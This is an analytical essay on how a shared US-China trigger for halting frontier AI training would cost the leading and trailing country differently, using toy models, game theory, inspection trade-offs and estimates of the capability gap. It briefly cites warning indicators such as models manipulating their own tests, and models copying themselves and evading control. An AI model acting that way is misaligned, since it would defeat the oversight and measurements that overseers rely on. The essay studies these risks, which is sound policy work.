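# How a shared AI halt trigger costs the leading and the trailing power differently

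## What a shared halt trigger is and why it can bind two countries unequally

A halt trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges the parties to an agreement to stop specified AI training once it is met. The condition might be a measured ability of a model, such as giving a novice working help with a biological weapon. The idea matters most for the United States and China, where companies do most of the world's frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models. American models are ahead at present, so the United States is the leading power and China the trailing power. The lag between them is the time China would need to match what the best American model can do today. The two governments have no halt trigger in force. If they adopted one, it would burden them unequally because one country would reach the condition first, the two countries' companies release models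 differently, and the United States has far more computing power.

### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a condition, someone to check whether it holds, a list of who must stop doing what, and a rule for ending the halt.

A scheme for individual companies has all four parts. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, describes it. A company may deploy a model only after it has given a persuasive argument that the model is harmless and will stay under human control. If outside auditors judge that the argument fails, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Two rival states have no auditor above them, so they would have to negotiate what triggers a halt, who judges whether it has been triggered, what stops, and how long the halt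 lasts.

Shlomit Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) comes closest to a version for states. It proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on early warning indicators, and slow or pause specified development steps when these show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Candidate indicators include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI performs by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. Wagman wants the trigger to activate before the capability arrives because intervention may come too late once a model can copy itself and evade control. Westover has the same worry about the company scheme and compares it to driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

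An early condition is safer but easier to dispute, because nobody can point to the dangerous thing itself. Westover also does not think anyone can yet make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement. If their judgement stopped a whole national industry, the losing side would presumably question the auditors.

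Measurement is also harder between rivals. Evaluators working inside a company can learn a great deal about it, but, as Wagman points out, Beijing cannot tell from their presence whether an American laboratory has secretly continued its work, nor can Washington tell whether Beijing is complying.

The two main options are a separate halt, in which each country stops only when its own models meet the condition, and a joint halt, in which both stop as soon as either country's models do. What the countries must stop matters as much as who must stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that delaying one pretraining run, the large first stage of training, by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days in the median case. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A trigger that stops big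 training runs but not research might therefore achieve very little.

The company scheme has a built-in exit, but a halt between states could last much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The proposed halt would last until developers could build such AI safely, potentially for decades. A joint halt that long could keep the two countries in roughly the order they held when it began.

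### How a trigger differs from a compute cap and from pacing

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. A compute cap sets a fixed ceiling, usually on the compute used in one training run, and applies from the first day regardless of what any model can do. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the ceiling, so the ban would rule out training runs of that size as soon as it took effect.

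Some advocates of a pause prefer caps for that reason. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argued that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot deal with failures nobody has foreseen, whereas compute is an objective quantity and a limit on it takes effect before the danger appears. They concede that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed cap goes out of date. They propose that an expert panel revise the cap with the help of broad capability tests, which means the cap would still depend partly on measured capability.

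Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap that would let training continue but limit research on new capabilities to 15 percent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year.

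Halt triggers overlap with other proposals for slowing AI development, and writers use the terms differently. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Like a halt trigger, this rule takes effect when a particular event occurs, but it restricts one use of a finished model and does not stop training. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) defines pacing as any intervention that delays the arrival of a given level of capability, which would include a halt. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) sharply distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed, from a pause, which stops progress and resumes it later from a worse position. Leicht considers a pause a blunder, but adds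 that no one knows how to put pacing into operation.

### Why both governments could fear the same thing and price the halt differently

Wagman argues that neither government benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight, speed up the development of their own successors or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm. This is plausible because much of the harm would spread beyond the country that caused it. A group that obtained a biological weapon with the help of an American model could start an epidemic in China, and a Chinese model could help a group start one in the United States. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' September summit.

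Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with shrinking human involvement, is the harder case. Amodei describes a range, from models that write code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. A trigger would need a line somewhere between the two. The capability beyond that line is valuable as well as dangerous, because whoever has it first may pull away from everyone else.

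Suppose a halt would lower the probability of a catastrophe by *p*, the catastrophe would do a country damage *D*, and the country would lose *C* by stopping. The halt is worth having for that country when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. Two governments could agree on *p* and *D* and still reach different answers, because *C* depends on what each would have done with the time. The leader's loss includes the chance to be first, while the trailing power's includes the chance to catch up or overtake. A government may also compare its *C* with its rival's and refuse a halt that would benefit both countries because the rival would benefit more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains.

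The estimate of *p* may depend on the rival. Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. An American official who shares that view may believe that a halt China evades would do more harm than no halt.

### Where the inequality comes from

The order of arrival matters because the two countries would reach a capability threshold at different times. If only the leader stops, it gradually loses its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both stop when the leader reaches the threshold, the trailing power must give up training because of a test on the leader's model, while its own models are still below the threshold.

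The two countries also release models differently. Leading Chinese developers often publish open weights, the learned parameters that let anyone download, run and alter a model. The leading American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. A halt could not recall a published model, and people outside the agreement could go on training it, so negotiators might want to limit publication as well as training, which would mainly restrict Chinese developers. Rivals can also copy part of a closed model's ability cheaply by training on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect a purely American slowdown to slow Chinese companies as well, since it would leave them weaker models to distil from and less to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*,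 warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and algorithmic secrets.

Compute is the largest of the gaps. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage at about nine to one and describes it as a lead of several years, compared with a few months in research. More compute does not speed up research in proportion, because researchers cannot run every step in parallel. A leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. But the United States could deploy about nine times as much AI once models are trained. Parrack was writing about pacing, but the same reasoning implies that a halt confined to training would remove the leader's advantage in research speed but not its advantage in deployment.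 American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, help preserve the compute gap, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking coordination with China.

### Two opposite suspicions

The trailing power can suspect that a halt is meant to preserve the leader's advantage, while the leading power can suspect that it is meant to let its rival catch up, or will have that effect in practice.

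American arguments about pacing in 2026 already included both suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked that the company calling for a slower race was the one winning it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. These complaints were by Americans about an American firm, so they show only that the suspicion arises easily when a leader proposes restraint. The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expresses the leading power's fear that a slowdown would help its rival.

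### What exists today, and how far the evidence reaches

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that Washington's says "super intelligence" where Beijing's says "AI". The quoted commitments include no capability threshold or duty to stop training. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

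At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers the use of AI in war but not the training of AI. The White House accord of September, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), is voluntary and binds no one in China.

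There is no shared halt trigger to observe, so nobody can measure what a country would lose under one. Most of the direct evidence from 2026 concerns proposals to pace or pause AI, and it does not automatically apply to halt triggers. Parrack finds that the United States could tolerate pacing, partly because it could slow down and still spend, say, twice as much on research as China. A halt would remove that option. Support for pacing does not imply support for a halt either. Amodei argues for pacing but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The objection that a slowdown helps China is strong against an American halt alone but much weaker against a joint halt that both sides can verify. Formal models, laboratory experiments and past arms agreements can fill some of the gap, but they deal with simplified players or with other weapons. Any conclusion about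 halt triggers drawn from this material is an inference and should be labeled as one.

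## Models of who pays under each halting rule

A hypothetical numerical example shows how the choice of rule shifts the burden of a halt from one country to the other. The leader starts at 100 capability points and the follower at 84, and both gain 2 points a month, so the follower needs 8 months to match the leader's current models. The trigger is 110 points. If neither country stops, the leader reaches it in month 5 and the follower in month 13.

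### The same race under three rules

Under a separate halt, the leader stops in month 5 and the follower carries on. By month 13 the follower has also reached 110 and must stop. The leader has waited 8 months and lost its whole 16-point lead, while the follower has given up nothing so far.

Under a joint halt, both countries stop in month 5, the leader at 110 points and the follower at 94. The lead stays at 16 points while the halt lasts.

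If pacing halves both countries' speed after month 5, the gap stays at 16 points, but the follower's lag doubles. The follower now covers only 1 point a month, so it needs 16 months to reach the leader's current position.

| Rule | Leader in month 13 | Follower in month 13 | Gap | Time the follower needs to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 126 | 110 | 16 points | 8 months |
| Separate halt | 110 | 110 | none | none |
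| Joint halt | 110 | 94 | 16 points | 8 months, once training resumes |
| Half speed after month 5 | 118 | 102 | 16 points | 16 months |

By month 13, the joint halt leaves each country 16 points below where it would be with no halt, so the leader can rightly say that it is fair in the sense that both give up the same amount. But the follower can rightly object that the leader can go on using 110-point models in its economy and armed forces, while the follower has only 94-point models.

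What each side loses by halting depends a good deal on the follower's speed. A follower gaining 3 points a month reaches 110 shortly before month 9, so under a separate halt the leader waits less than 4 months. Without any agreement, the same follower would draw level with the leader in month 16, but a joint halt in month 5 would prevent this. A follower gaining only 1 point a month reaches 110 in month 26, so under a separate halt the leader would wait 21 months.

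The choice of rule also matters more the further behind the follower is, so real estimates of the lag are important. If both countries again advance 2 points a month and the follower starts at 96, the leader waits 2 months under a separate halt, and a joint halt preserves a gap of only 4 points. If the follower starts at 60, the wait is 20 months and the gap is 40 points.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. It includes the capability gap between them because the leading state may pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

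### A follower that learns from the leader

The example assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader. In practice, followers learn from leaders through published research, copied methods and distillation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two sources of progress. The follower's own research adds *a* points a month, and learning from the leader closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader halts, the follower slows as the gap shrinks, because it has less left to learn. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the follower catches up after (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

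Suppose that 0.4 of the follower's 2 points a month come from its own research and 1.6 from learning, and that learning always adds a tenth of the remaining gap, which starts at 16 points. Eight months into a separate halt, the leader would still be about 5 points ahead. The follower would need about 16 months to draw level, twice as long as it would at a steady 2 points a month.

In Gan's scenario, a follower 6 months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Both figures are taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not measurements. Gan works backwards from them to calculate the share of the follower's progress that must come from learning, which is 81 percent at the start. If the true share is much lower, the follower would catch up in little more than the original 6 months. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, which is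 closer to that case.

In Gan's model, a leader that halts alone eventually loses its whole lead, but one that only slows down can keep part of it. The follower never overtakes as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 0.4 points a month in the example. If the leader alone slowed to 1 point a month, its lead would shrink from 16 points towards 6 and settle there.

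A leader might choose something like a separate halt without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge improves at a steady, slower rate. Once the best model is more capable than safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both develop only as fast as safety knowledge improves.

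Whether this happens depends on the level of risk. At low risk, mutual restraint cannot last. At high risk, racing regardless of what the other firm does stops being an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one numerical case, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing, and this tiny difference is enough to make it race. A leader whose models are already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle also races, because waiting would take too long.

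Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model lose only profits in a disaster, and the two note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the players also counted the harm to society. Governments presumably would count it, at least for their own citizens.

The case for making the follower stop as well depends on how the danger ends. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both do, so a 12-month pause by the follower hardly seems worth demanding. But a joint pause can last longer without the leader losing its position, and a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent. These figures all rest on the assumption that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI ends the danger for both. If each country's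 programme instead remains dangerous until that country finishes, the chance of catastrophe under the same 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

### Hiding a crossing and announcing one early

A separate halt gives the leader a reason to hide that it has reached the trigger. Each month of concealment preserves 2 points of its lead, and 8 months preserves all of it. The follower later has the same incentive. If it reaches 110 in month 13 and hides this while the leader is still stopped, it moves ahead by 2 points a month.

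Companies can hide that they have crossed the threshold because they may use their best models internally long before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their game. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can react, so at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. At high risk, they can sustain it however long the delay is, because a firm that races in secret still risks the same disaster.

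Under a joint halt the leader's incentive reverses, because its announcement also stops the follower. If both move at the same speed, the gap is 16 points whenever the halt begins, so announcing early doesn't widen the lead. It does stop the follower at a lower level, 86 instead of 94 if the leader declares a crossing in month 1 rather than month 5. The benefit is clearer if the follower is catching up. A follower advancing 3 points a month would be 15 points behind in month 1 and 11 behind in month 5, so declaring the crossing four months early preserves 4 points of the lead.

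An announcement under a separate halt hurts the country that makes it, which is a good reason to believe it. Under a joint halt it may help that country, so the follower would want proof, which would come from tests on the leader's most secret model.

When the shared danger is very large, a leader that expects to lose control of a 110-point model gains nothing by hiding it and training further. Only a leader that doubts the danger or trusts its own safeguards would want to. But a frightened leader and an opportunistic one would both declare a crossing as soon as they could, so the follower cannot tell them apart from the announcement alone, however grave the danger is.

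### What happens when training resumes

If both countries restart at the same time after a joint halt, with the leader at 110 and the follower at 94, the follower needs 8 months at its old speed to reach 110. But the parties might instead let each country resume once it can show that its next model is safe. This may be easier for the follower, because the leader already has experience with models between 94 and 110, while neither country has experience above 110. If the follower may train up to 110 while the leader waits, the joint halt turns into a separate one, and the lead is gone in 8 months. A follower could reasonably accept a joint halt in exchange for such a restart rule, and a leader could refuse a joint halt because of it.

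A follower that breaks the agreement may also move faster than it did before the halt, because companies could keep installing chips while training is paused. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Under that assumption, the capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months if it defects at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

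This limits how long an agreement can last. Gan scores the possible outcomes for each country on an arbitrary scale:

- Mutual restraint is worth 2.5.
- A race is worth 1.0.
- A secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2.
- Waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

Inspection has to catch cheating often enough that trying for the payoff of 3.2 isn't worth the risk, yet it must cost each country less than the 1.5 it gains from restraint. As the time left to respond shrinks, inspection has to be more intensive and so costs more. With Gan's figures, both conditions can hold until about month 19 of a pause. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to about month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 and would need about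 2.7 times as much monitoring.

These dates depend on assumed payoffs, which Gan sets equal for both countries. The model therefore shows how long a fair-minded bargain could last but not which country would lose more from it. It also requires only a low detection rate. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, but a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. If one success could end in human extinction, the parties would surely want a higher detection rate.

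Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who expect a limit to expire can use the time beforehand to prepare for faster work. The country with more chips could probably prepare more, so a restart on a known date might favour the leader even if both countries had fully obeyed the halt.

### When a rival's larger gain is a reason to refuse

So far the example has counted points and left out relative gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, gave the standard argument for why governments care about relative gains. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must worry that a partner could later become an enemy and use its gains against it. Grieco expressed a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* measures how much the state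 cares about the difference.

Suppose a halt is worth 10 to each country because it lowers the risk of catastrophe, but the follower loses 6 by stopping and the leader loses 1. The follower's net gain is 4 and the leader's is 9, so the follower's *U* is 4 − 5*k*. It refuses once *k* exceeds 0.8, even though the halt would leave it better off. The leader's *U* is 9 + 5*k*, so it accepts at any *k*, and the more it cares about relative position, the more it favours the halt. If the losses were reversed, as they might be under a separate halt, the leader would refuse once *k* exceeded 0.8.

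Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two weaknesses in this theory. Grieco wrote that a state will reject cooperation if its partner gains more, but his formula allows some such deals. With *k* at 0.5, the follower's *U* is 1.5, so it would accept a deal that gives the leader more than twice what the follower gets.

The other weakness, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco paid too little attention to what happens if there is no deal. Lieshout observed that a state may hate that an ally gains far more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction.

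The formula can include the value of avoiding the shared catastrophe, *B*. With the costs still at 6 and 1, the follower's *U* becomes *B* − 6 − 5*k*. Both countries receive *B*, so it raises the follower's own gain without changing the difference between them. A large enough *B* therefore outweighs the follower's envy of the other side's better terms. If *B* is 100 instead of 10, the follower refuses only when *k* exceeds 18.8.

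But this works only if the costs stay small while the danger grows. If everything is multiplied by 100, so that the catastrophe counts for 1,000 and the costs are 600 and 100, the follower again refuses at any *k* above 0.8. A government that regards permanent subjection to its rival as nearly as bad as extinction is in this position. *B* is also a probability multiplied by a loss, so for an official who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, *B* is only a hundredth of the loss. The risk of extinction is therefore a decisive reason to agree only for governments that think extinction fairly likely and much worse than losing the race.

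Scholars disagree about how bad losing the AI race would be. Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the country in second place could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with AI-powered military dominance. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in effect in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that leads do not last, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that used the same approach four months later. If leads are that short-lived, neither the leader under a separate halt nor the follower under a joint halt loses much.

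Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement could make a lead last, though they doubt that progress would compound fast enough. Their evidence comes from ordinary competition between companies. That evidence is least relevant near the point where AI starts to improve itself, and a halt trigger would probably be set close to that point.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a country loses more by giving up AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something useful, whereas one that gives up advanced AI loses medicines and economic growth along with the weapons. Both sides would lose less under a halt that let them keep using their existing models, especially the country with the better models.

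Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but that this effect shrinks as the number of states grows. The effect is also much weaker if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. The first finding suggests that a halt between the United States and China would be hard to achieve, since Snidal found that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when there are two dominant players.

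The prisoner's dilemma disappears if the danger is high enough. In Gan's example, a secret advance by one country carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance rose above 34 percent and the other figures stayed the same, even a successful secret advance would be worth less than mutual restraint, so each country would prefer to stop as long as the other stopped. Each would still do better to race if the other raced, so both would need assurance that the other would stop.

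Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes states' concern about rivals' gains to their situation rather than their preferences. Even a state that doesn't care about its rival's gains for their own sake has reason to care when the rival could use them to attack successfully. On this view, *k* varies with the situation rather than being a fixed trait of governments. It would be high for an AI lead that might disarm an opponent and low for one that mainly increases software sales. Nuclear weapons may keep *k* low if China and the United States both believe that no AI lead could neutralise their deterrents.

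In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons states might care about a rival's gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains weakens as more states take part, but this has little bearing on a bargain in which only two countries matter.

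### Shifting power and promises that expire

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) recast relative gains as a commitment problem. Unequal gains block a deal only if the side that gains more cannot commit not to use its stronger position to demand further concessions later, and the two sides cannot divide the benefits in a way that keeps their bargaining power balanced. The usual remedy of answering each violation in kind may fail here because the weakened side can no longer retaliate effectively.

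Both halting rules create this problem, but for different countries. After a separate halt, the leader can no longer respond to cheating from a position of strength. During a joint halt, the leader keeps using better models than the follower has. If those models strengthen the leader's economy and armed forces, the follower will negotiate the restart from a weaker position. A leader's promise to share the benefits or restart on generous terms would have to hold after that shift in power. Side payments could in principle compensate the follower, but only if it receives them early or in a form the leader cannot take back.

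Fearon also noticed that states have to settle on one of many possible agreements before they can enforce it. A leader prefers a joint halt, a follower prefers a separate one, and both may prefer either halt to a race. Each then has a reason to hold out for its favourite, especially if the agreement will last a long time, because the winner enjoys the better terms for longer. A halt meant to last decades would therefore be especially hard to negotiate.

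In his model, each side concedes at a rate of *r*(*y* + *c*)/(*x* − *y*), where *x* and *y* are the yearly values of the better and the worse deal, *c* is the yearly cost of having no deal, and *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future. With a discount rate of 5 percent, deals worth 0.6 and 0.4, and a yearly cost of 0.6, each side concedes at a rate of 25 percent a year. Since either may concede first, the standoff lasts two years on average. If a growing danger raises the yearly cost to 3.6, the average falls to six months.

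Fear of catastrophe should speed up agreement, provided both governments feel it while they are negotiating. Each would still prefer the other to be more afraid. A richer country may also think it can wait longer. In 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, opposed giving up the arms race for little in return because he thought the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely. If the United States had a large advantage in compute, an American official could reason the same way today.

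Once an agreement exists, its stability depends on how much a side could gain by defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the defector's higher chance of winning the race with the protection from catastrophe that both sides lose when the race restarts. By this test, the best halting rule gives the first defector the smallest advantage.

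A joint halt protects well against cheating by the follower, which in the example would need 8 months of undetected training to catch up. It protects less well against cheating by the leader, whose secret progress adds to an existing lead. A separate halt ends with both countries at 110, where either can pull ahead as soon as it cheats. Gan similarly concludes that an agreement between equal rivals holds only if a cheater needs a fairly long head start, about seven months in that scenario, for the cheating to be decisive. The separate halt, which removes the inequality, may therefore be less stable than the joint one.

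According to Goldstein and Salib, a country that falls behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. A halt that both sides keep should reduce that incentive, since the gap in training stops growing. But if the follower suspects that the leader is still training in secret, the incentive is stronger than before the halt, because the follower has stopped and the leader may not have.

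### Inspection that reveals too much

Most of these problems would shrink if each country could see what the other was doing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states so often refuse to allow this. A workable agreement must let the inspecting side detect cheating without revealing so much that it gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

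In their model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Strong temptations and slow responses make agreements harder, but only the other information inspection reveals can make them impossible. Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime.

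Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when the activity is small, quick or hard to distinguish from civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. AI training seems to meet most of these conditions. Large training runs need big data centres, which are hard to conceal, but those centres also serve ordinary customers. According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the general difficulty with dual-use technology is that states want to restrain its military uses without limiting valuable civilian ones. Inspectors would also need to examine the same buildings and computer systems that hold the methods for improving models.

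AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes intrusive inspections, in which inspectors would work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them about their work, and have physical access to hardware and research projects. This would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide, but a rival's inspectors would also learn a great deal about how to build the best models.

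Inspection would burden the two powers unevenly. The leader has more technical knowledge worth stealing, and every secret that reaches the follower shortens the lag. A joint halt with inspection could thus become a slow version of a separate halt, with the leader gradually losing its lead as inspectors learned its secrets. The follower has a different worry. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is riskier for a state that controls its press and conceals much of its economic and military activity than for one where civilian firms run the relevant sites and much is already public. That description fits China better than the United States.

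Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the loss of secrets exposed by inspection. At the start of the pause, each country gains 1.5 from restraint and spends about 0.86 on inspection, for a net gain of about 0.64. If inspection also exposed secrets worth more than that to either country, that country would refuse to sign, and the agreement that Gan expects to last 19 months would never begin.

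*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that this trade-off makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, but argues that control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could succeed even if the trade-off is less than ideal. Coe and Vaynman's own reasoning offers some support for this. A state that expects to lose control of what it builds has less to gain from cheating, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it and inspections can be less intrusive.

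That helps only while both governments believe that a secret project would be fatal to its owner. If one thinks its engineers could keep such a system under control, it will still be tempted to cheat, and the other will demand inspections that account for this. Fear of extinction also doesn't discourage governments from using inspections for sabotage. A government that learned where its rival's data centres were vulnerable could attack them without training anything dangerous, and might even regard the attack as a safety measure.

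## Measurements of the gap in capability and compute

The length of the trailing country's lag largely determines how much each country would lose from a halt. Estimates from 2026 range from two to eight months, though some of the best-known are percentages.

### Estimates of the American lead

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists Anthropic at 1,503 points in March 2026, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek at 1,449 and 1,424. According to The Next Web (2026), the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, scored 1,464 points, which was 39 points, or 2.7 percent,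 behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2023 the gap had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on which standard test of AI models was used.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index and uses it to measure the lag in months. Every model that led this index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

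The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found a lag of about eight months, roughly the time since OpenAI had released GPT-5, which performed about as well. CAISI (2026) borrowed its method from educational testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)), so it succeeds half the time when *θ* equals *δ*. CAISI estimated both values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

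DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only two months. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI fixed its list before it had any results and included unpublished tasks, which developers are much less likely to have trained on. Its figure is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's, though Beijing might not accept a measurement by an American agency.

The lead looked smaller still after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Arena voters ranked the model above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months may have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 came third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's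 GPT-5.6-Sol. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reported that its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index in April, against 57 for the three best American models.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a rough guide to the national gap because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as an American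 model from the previous December.

Chinese developers seem to hold a similar view in private. DeepSeek researchers put the gap at about three to six months in internal discussions in October, according to a report in The Information summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

| Estimate | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models on Arena | 2.7 percent |
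| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | American and Chinese models on a combined index | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best closed and open models on the same index | 4 months on average |
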